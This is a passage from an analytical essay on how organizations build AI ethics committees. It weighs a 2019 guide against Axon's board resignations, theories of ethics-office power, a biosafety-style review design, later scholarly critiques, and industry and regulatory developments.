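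The nine explained their resignations the next day in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They had known their role was "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before. This time, they wrote, it had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, called this "jumping over the head of the board" in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

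Advice had worked on other occasions. The nine credited the board with persuading Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. But Axon could still change its mind, and in 2025 it began a trial of facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, over Friedman's objections, Sentinel Colorado reported. The drone project stopped only after the board members threatened to leave, a threat they could make only once. Public criticism may also have contributed to the halt, since Smith said he was responding to "feedback".

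A veto might not have been enough, because the board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings and so had no proposal to reject. It would also have needed an enforceable rule requiring Axon to consult it before announcing a plan. Armed drones in schools are surely the kind of sensitive project for which Sandler, Basl and Tiell think strong authority may be appropriate. Their neutrality makes sense for most projects, but they could have recommended compulsory review and binding approval for the most dangerous ones.

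### What gives an ethics office power?

Formal authority is only part of power, since a company can give a committee a veto and then starve it of staff or abolish it. Biddle and colleagues define power as the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Drawing on a 1971 theory of organizations, they argue that an ethics office has power only if it meets three conditions:

- it copes effectively with uncertainty that the organization faces, such as how a new system will affect people or how regulators will react;
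- it is hard to replace, for instance because no one else combines its ethical and technical skills;
- it is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and the organization's main work would quickly suffer without it.

To have power, an office must meet all three conditions to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more power it has. The bank's advisory committee might be expert and hard to replace, but it wouldn't be central if lending carried on unchanged without it. The approval committee is central as long as no loan model can launch without its consent. If the chief executive could drop that rule without consequences, the committee would have much less power than it appears to have from its charter.

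Biddle and colleagues call an office without power "merely symbolic" and see such offices as a common route to ethics washing. They consider the objection that this view is too demanding, because even a weak office may do some good. For example, its flyers about social responsibility might prompt a researcher to think about a harm she had overlooked. They accept that this could happen. They claim only that the office itself is performative, not that every company with a weak office is ethics washing.

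This reply does not fully answer the objection. They define a symbolic office as one that doesn't promote ethical values, but if the flyers change what the researcher does, the office has promoted them. Axon's board is a more serious example. The company could operate without it, so it was probably not central, yet its members had real influence over products for several years. The test seems better at predicting whether an office will prevail in a serious conflict with management than whether it does any good.

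Biddle and colleagues think that an ethics office gains power when customers, governments, or important investors and employees press a company to behave well. On this view, regulation is one of the few things that can make an office hard to ignore. Sandler, Basl and Tiell appeal to companies' self-interest by telling them that building ethics capacity could help them avoid "strict oversight", but a company that avoided it might have less reason to listen to its own committee.

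Even a powerful office can be part of ethics washing. It may be too small for the company it oversees, as the team of 12 with 2,000 deployments may have been. The company may follow its review rules except when a deadline is close, or managers may use the office to hide misconduct. To detect such problems, Biddle and colleagues suggest asking whether the office has ever refused a project, what its budget is, who can dismiss its members, and whether employees may criticize the company freely. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office has a duty to answer these questions, and that refusing to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof of it.

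## How was the report received, and how does its advice look now?

### Press and trade coverage

Jared Council covered the guide in the Wall Street Journal on 30 August 2019. He highlighted its claim that committees are good at bringing experts together and developing standards for hard ethical decisions.

Tiell promoted the guide eleven weeks later in his Harvard Business Review article, where he wrote that it "can serve as a manual". That overstates its use, because a manual tells readers what to do, and "Building Data and AI Ethics Committees" states that it "does not recommend a specific form" of committee. A bank deciding how much authority to give its committee would find a range of powers, from giving voluntary advice to halting a launch, but no recommendation about which to choose. Tiell's selection of the guide's questions covers success, values, expertise, purview and standards,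 but leaves out authority.

Tiell's article adds a proposal for recourse, which the guide barely considers. He wants people whom an AI system has treated badly to be able to complain to the engineer or team responsible for the product, to an internal body such as the ethics committee, and to an outside body such as a regulator. In the guide, project teams bring cases to the committee. If the bank adopted Tiell's suggestion, rejected borrowers could bring cases too, and the committee would hear about problems that the lending team had missed or chosen not to report.

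The trade press received the report well. Bolster (2020), in *Is Your AI Ethical?*, recommended it as "expert guidance" and reproduced seven of its questions, including the one about authority. Bolster, who led a machine-learning team at a security company, had in mind the allegations Apple and Goldman Sachs faced in late 2019 that the Apple Card's algorithm discriminated against women. The allegations came after two well-known technologists received credit limits 10 to 20 times higher than their wives'. Bolster doesn't work out what an ethics committee would have done about the case.

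DBTA's *Ethical Governance Is the Foundation for Ethical AI* also refers readers to the guide, but its main advice conflicts with the guide's. It recommends that organizations use their existing governance functions where they can, instead of creating "additional, parallel decision-making structures", and it leaves responsibility for an AI system with the owner of the product that contains it. This would cost less than a new committee and be closer to daily work. But if the bank gave the job to the group that already approves its products, the decision might stay with the people who most want the launch.

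Neither Tiell nor Bolster names an organization that had used the guide. Tiell praises Salesforce, a business-software company, for its ethics committee, but doesn't connect it to the guide. Press mentions and academic citations show that people thought the guide worth reading, but not that anyone used it to build a committee.

Northeastern University has since set up an AI ethics advisory board, and some of its members review products that outside organizations submit. The board may not owe anything to the guide, but it could serve the smaller organizations that Sandler, Basl and Tiell thought might need outside experts. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that such a board can be effective only if it has the power to change how a company designs and deploys a product that breaches its principles. A company that voluntarily submits a product to Northeastern's board can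 presumably ignore the board's advice.

### A design borrowed from biosafety

Jordan (2019) was politely dismissive of the report in an early scholarly response, *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*. She complained that many people had called for AI review boards but hardly anyone had designed one, and mentioned the report in a parenthesis as "some preliminary work".

Sara Jordan, a public-administration scholar at Virginia Tech, took as her main model the Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews US research on recombinant DNA and dangerous organisms. The guide doesn't discuss these committees. They sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups by how likely and how serious the harm would be, which helps determine how much review an experiment gets. Some experiments are exempt, some require researchers only to notify the committee when they start, and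 others can't start until the committee approves them. The most worrying also need approval from the director of the National Institutes of Health.

Jordan proposed four similar groups for AI:

- group 1 poses no threat to people's welfare or their capacity to make decisions, like a game that adjusts to its player;
- group 2 could do limited harm if nobody takes precautions, like a diagnostic tool that erodes doctors' own skills;
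- group 3 could do significant harm, so researchers should develop countermeasures alongside the system;
- group 4 could do irreparable harm, like a superintelligent system that escapes human control.

Under this scheme, researchers would notify a local committee about group 1 projects and wait for its approval of group 2 projects. Projects in the top two groups would also go to a federal committee. The amount of scrutiny would therefore depend on a published scale, whereas under the guide the project team initially decides how much review it needs.

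Jordan also suggests a public register of AI projects, like those for clinical trials. Drug companies already list their trials publicly while protecting commercial secrets, so a register may be a practical answer to the guide's conflict between openness and confidentiality. She warns that researchers become frustrated, and sometimes evade the rules, when a review board offers no proper way to appeal. The guide describes how a team can resubmit a project after making changes, but not how it can challenge a decision it thinks is wrong.

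Jordan's design has serious limits as a substitute for the guide. It covers research, not the products a company sells, and its federal committee would need authority from Congress. Its risk groups mainly reflect worries that people will become dependent on machines or lose control of them, and they hardly address discrimination. A lending model that refuses twice as many reliable borrowers in one poor district would probably fall into group 2, beside her example of autocorrect software that weakens people's grammar. Matching the level of review to the risk is a good idea, but a company would have to write its own risk scale.

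### Did the guide lack "breadth and depth"?

Schuett and colleagues gave the guide both its highest praise and its harshest review in April 2023. They called the guide, which they described as an Accenture white paper, the most important earlier work for their purposes. But they also wrote that it "lacks both breadth and depth", because it discusses only a handful of design considerations and doesn't go into detail. They objected too that it doesn't focus on leading AI companies or on reducing risk. They kept these criticisms in the journal version of their paper, published in 2024.

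The complaint about breadth is hard to accept. The guide's roadmap has twenty questions, and it devotes more space than the 2023 paper to how a committee turns values into working rules and how it can clear low-risk projects quickly. It also explains how outsiders might audit the committee, whereas Schuett and colleagues list oversight of the board among the gaps in their own paper.

They have a better case on depth:

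| Design choice | Accenture, 2019 | Schuett and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | Inside a department, independent of departments, or an outside body; no legal forms | An internal team or committee, or a separate company or nonprofit under contract |
| Size | Depends on the organization's size and activities; no number | Most existing boards have 10 to 20 members; more cases need more members |
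| Pay | Not discussed | None, expenses or full pay; full-time members need full pay |
| Voting | Quorum, majority, secrecy, individual vetoes and dissenting reports | Also abstention, proxy votes, emergency meetings and notice periods |
| Binding force | Anything from voluntary advice to power to stop a project | Same range, plus what a contract can enforce and when a company may override the board |

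The report's most surprising omission is cost. It says that a committee must be "adequately resourced", but not how much money that might take. By 2023 there were figures to cite. Axon had paid its board members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended and their travel expenses. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, had a budget of $20 million a year. Sandler, Basl and Tiell couldn't have cited Meta's budget, since its board didn't start work until 2020, but they could have told readers to set a budget and decide who controls it. Schuett and colleagues recommend an arrangement like Meta's, in which the company pays for the board through a trust funded several years ahead, so that it can't threaten to cut off the money after an unwelcome decision.

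The 2023 paper is also more precise about how far a board's decisions can bind a company. A company and a separate outside board can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow the board's decisions. If the company refuses, it may owe damages, but the board can't force it to comply. An internal committee has even less legal protection. A contract with an outside board can also let the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same majority as the board did. If the bank had such a board and the board rejected a lending model by a two-thirds vote, the bank's directors would need a two-thirds vote of their own to launch it, which would be much harder to get than one executive's signature.

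The guide has the project team describe its own project, and suggests giving it clear instructions about what to include. Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, worry that a company might withhold facts or bury them in long documents. They advise boards to check important claims against several sources, including employees they trust.

Sandler had anticipated the complaint about detail. "This paper is meant to start the process," he said in Northeastern University's announcement. The guide achieved that aim, and the 2021 follow-up by Basl and colleagues added some of the missing depth on values and principles. But being a starting point is a weaker defence for leaving out pay, which any organization would have to settle before inviting its first outside member.

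In their 2023 paper, Schuett and colleagues conclude that ethics boards have no original role in a company, because they support, complement or duplicate work that other bodies already do. Though they don't direct it at the guide, this may be the most damaging point in the paper. They think an extra layer of protection is still worth having when the stakes are high. This fits an AI company that might release a dangerous model better than it fits a bank with a small lending tool. The bank might do as well to strengthen its existing risk department, and the guide doesn't compare the two options.

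### What companies do now

Companies have become more organized about AI ethics since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, concerned employees often worked on AI ethics on their own initiative, and some developers discovered bias in their models by chance. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and internal audits. Some leading firms have created steering committees or oversight boards, with members from several departments, to turn ethical goals into product requirements, which is much of what Sandler, Basl and Tiell wanted a committee to do.

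Support from management has not kept up. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, companies gave this work a lower priority than building and launching AI. The people responsible for it are short of staff and have to fit their checks into other teams' schedules. Managers resist when a check would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups find the work even harder.

Deng and colleagues conclude in their review that formal review boards are relatively rare, and that those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Sandler, Basl and Tiell had warned about all three problems in 2019. Deng and colleagues also discuss a 2024 proposal by Hadley and colleagues for an Algorithm Review Board, modelled on institutional review boards, that would bring outsiders and several departments into high-stakes decisions.

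These findings also help explain why published values had so little effect, which the guide asserted without explaining. Over 100 of the papers found that companies' guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives found that organizations struggled to use the guidelines published by big technology companies, largely because these didn't correspond to particular stages of building an AI system. A committee that works through cases could help people apply such guidelines, but it could do much less about the low priority managers give to ethics, which the reviewed papers report at least as often as the abstractness of guidelines.

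The review also supports the guide's insistence on expert members, since even people whose job includes this work often lack the training for it. In a 2022 study of fairness software, Deng and other researchers found that some participants tried to prevent bias by simply removing a sensitive attribute such as sex from the data. The lending team in the earlier example made much the same mistake when it asked for an expedited review because its model didn't use addresses.

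Deng and colleagues had better evidence about what employees think than about what works. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews that a review board lacks authority, but not how many harmful products it prevented. The studies also focus heavily on the US, and few cover generative AI or the companies that build the most advanced models. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has its own ethics committee, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

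### Rules from outside

Sandler, Basl and Tiell wrote in 2019 that there were "few legal requirements to guide decisions" about AI ethics and "virtually no guidance" on building a committee. Neither is true now, though there is no sign that their report caused the change.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a European bank's lending model will face specific legal duties. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Once the duties apply, the bank's committee will have a legal minimum to work from and can concentrate on what the law leaves open. Deng and colleagues found that even the prospect of regulation leads companies to hire staff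 and write policies, so banks may prepare despite the delay.

The US government has relied largely on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House they would test their systems before release, with some help from independent experts. The commitments didn't define a passing result, so each company had to set its own standard. The first AI ethics committees had the same problem. Deng and colleagues also point out that outside evaluators aren't truly independent if the company pays them and sets the terms of their work.

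They also warn about "symbolic compliance", in which a company satisfies a regulator with committees and paperwork but doesn't change what it does. They cite research on US anti-discrimination law, which found that personnel departments' procedures could become disconnected from real reform. The guide's impartial-citizen test is open to the same abuse, because a company can extensively document its diligence about a product it never intended to change.

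Some AI companies have adopted rules for more than one stage of a system's development. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks such as biological weapons, OpenAI reviews a highly capable model's safeguards before release. It also requires safeguards during development for models that reach the most dangerous level. A company that reviews a system repeatedly doesn't have to choose between an early review and a late one. But a general-purpose model could pass all of these reviews and still help a bank refuse reliable borrowers. That harm depends on the bank's data and how it uses the model, so the bank would have to examine its own lending system.
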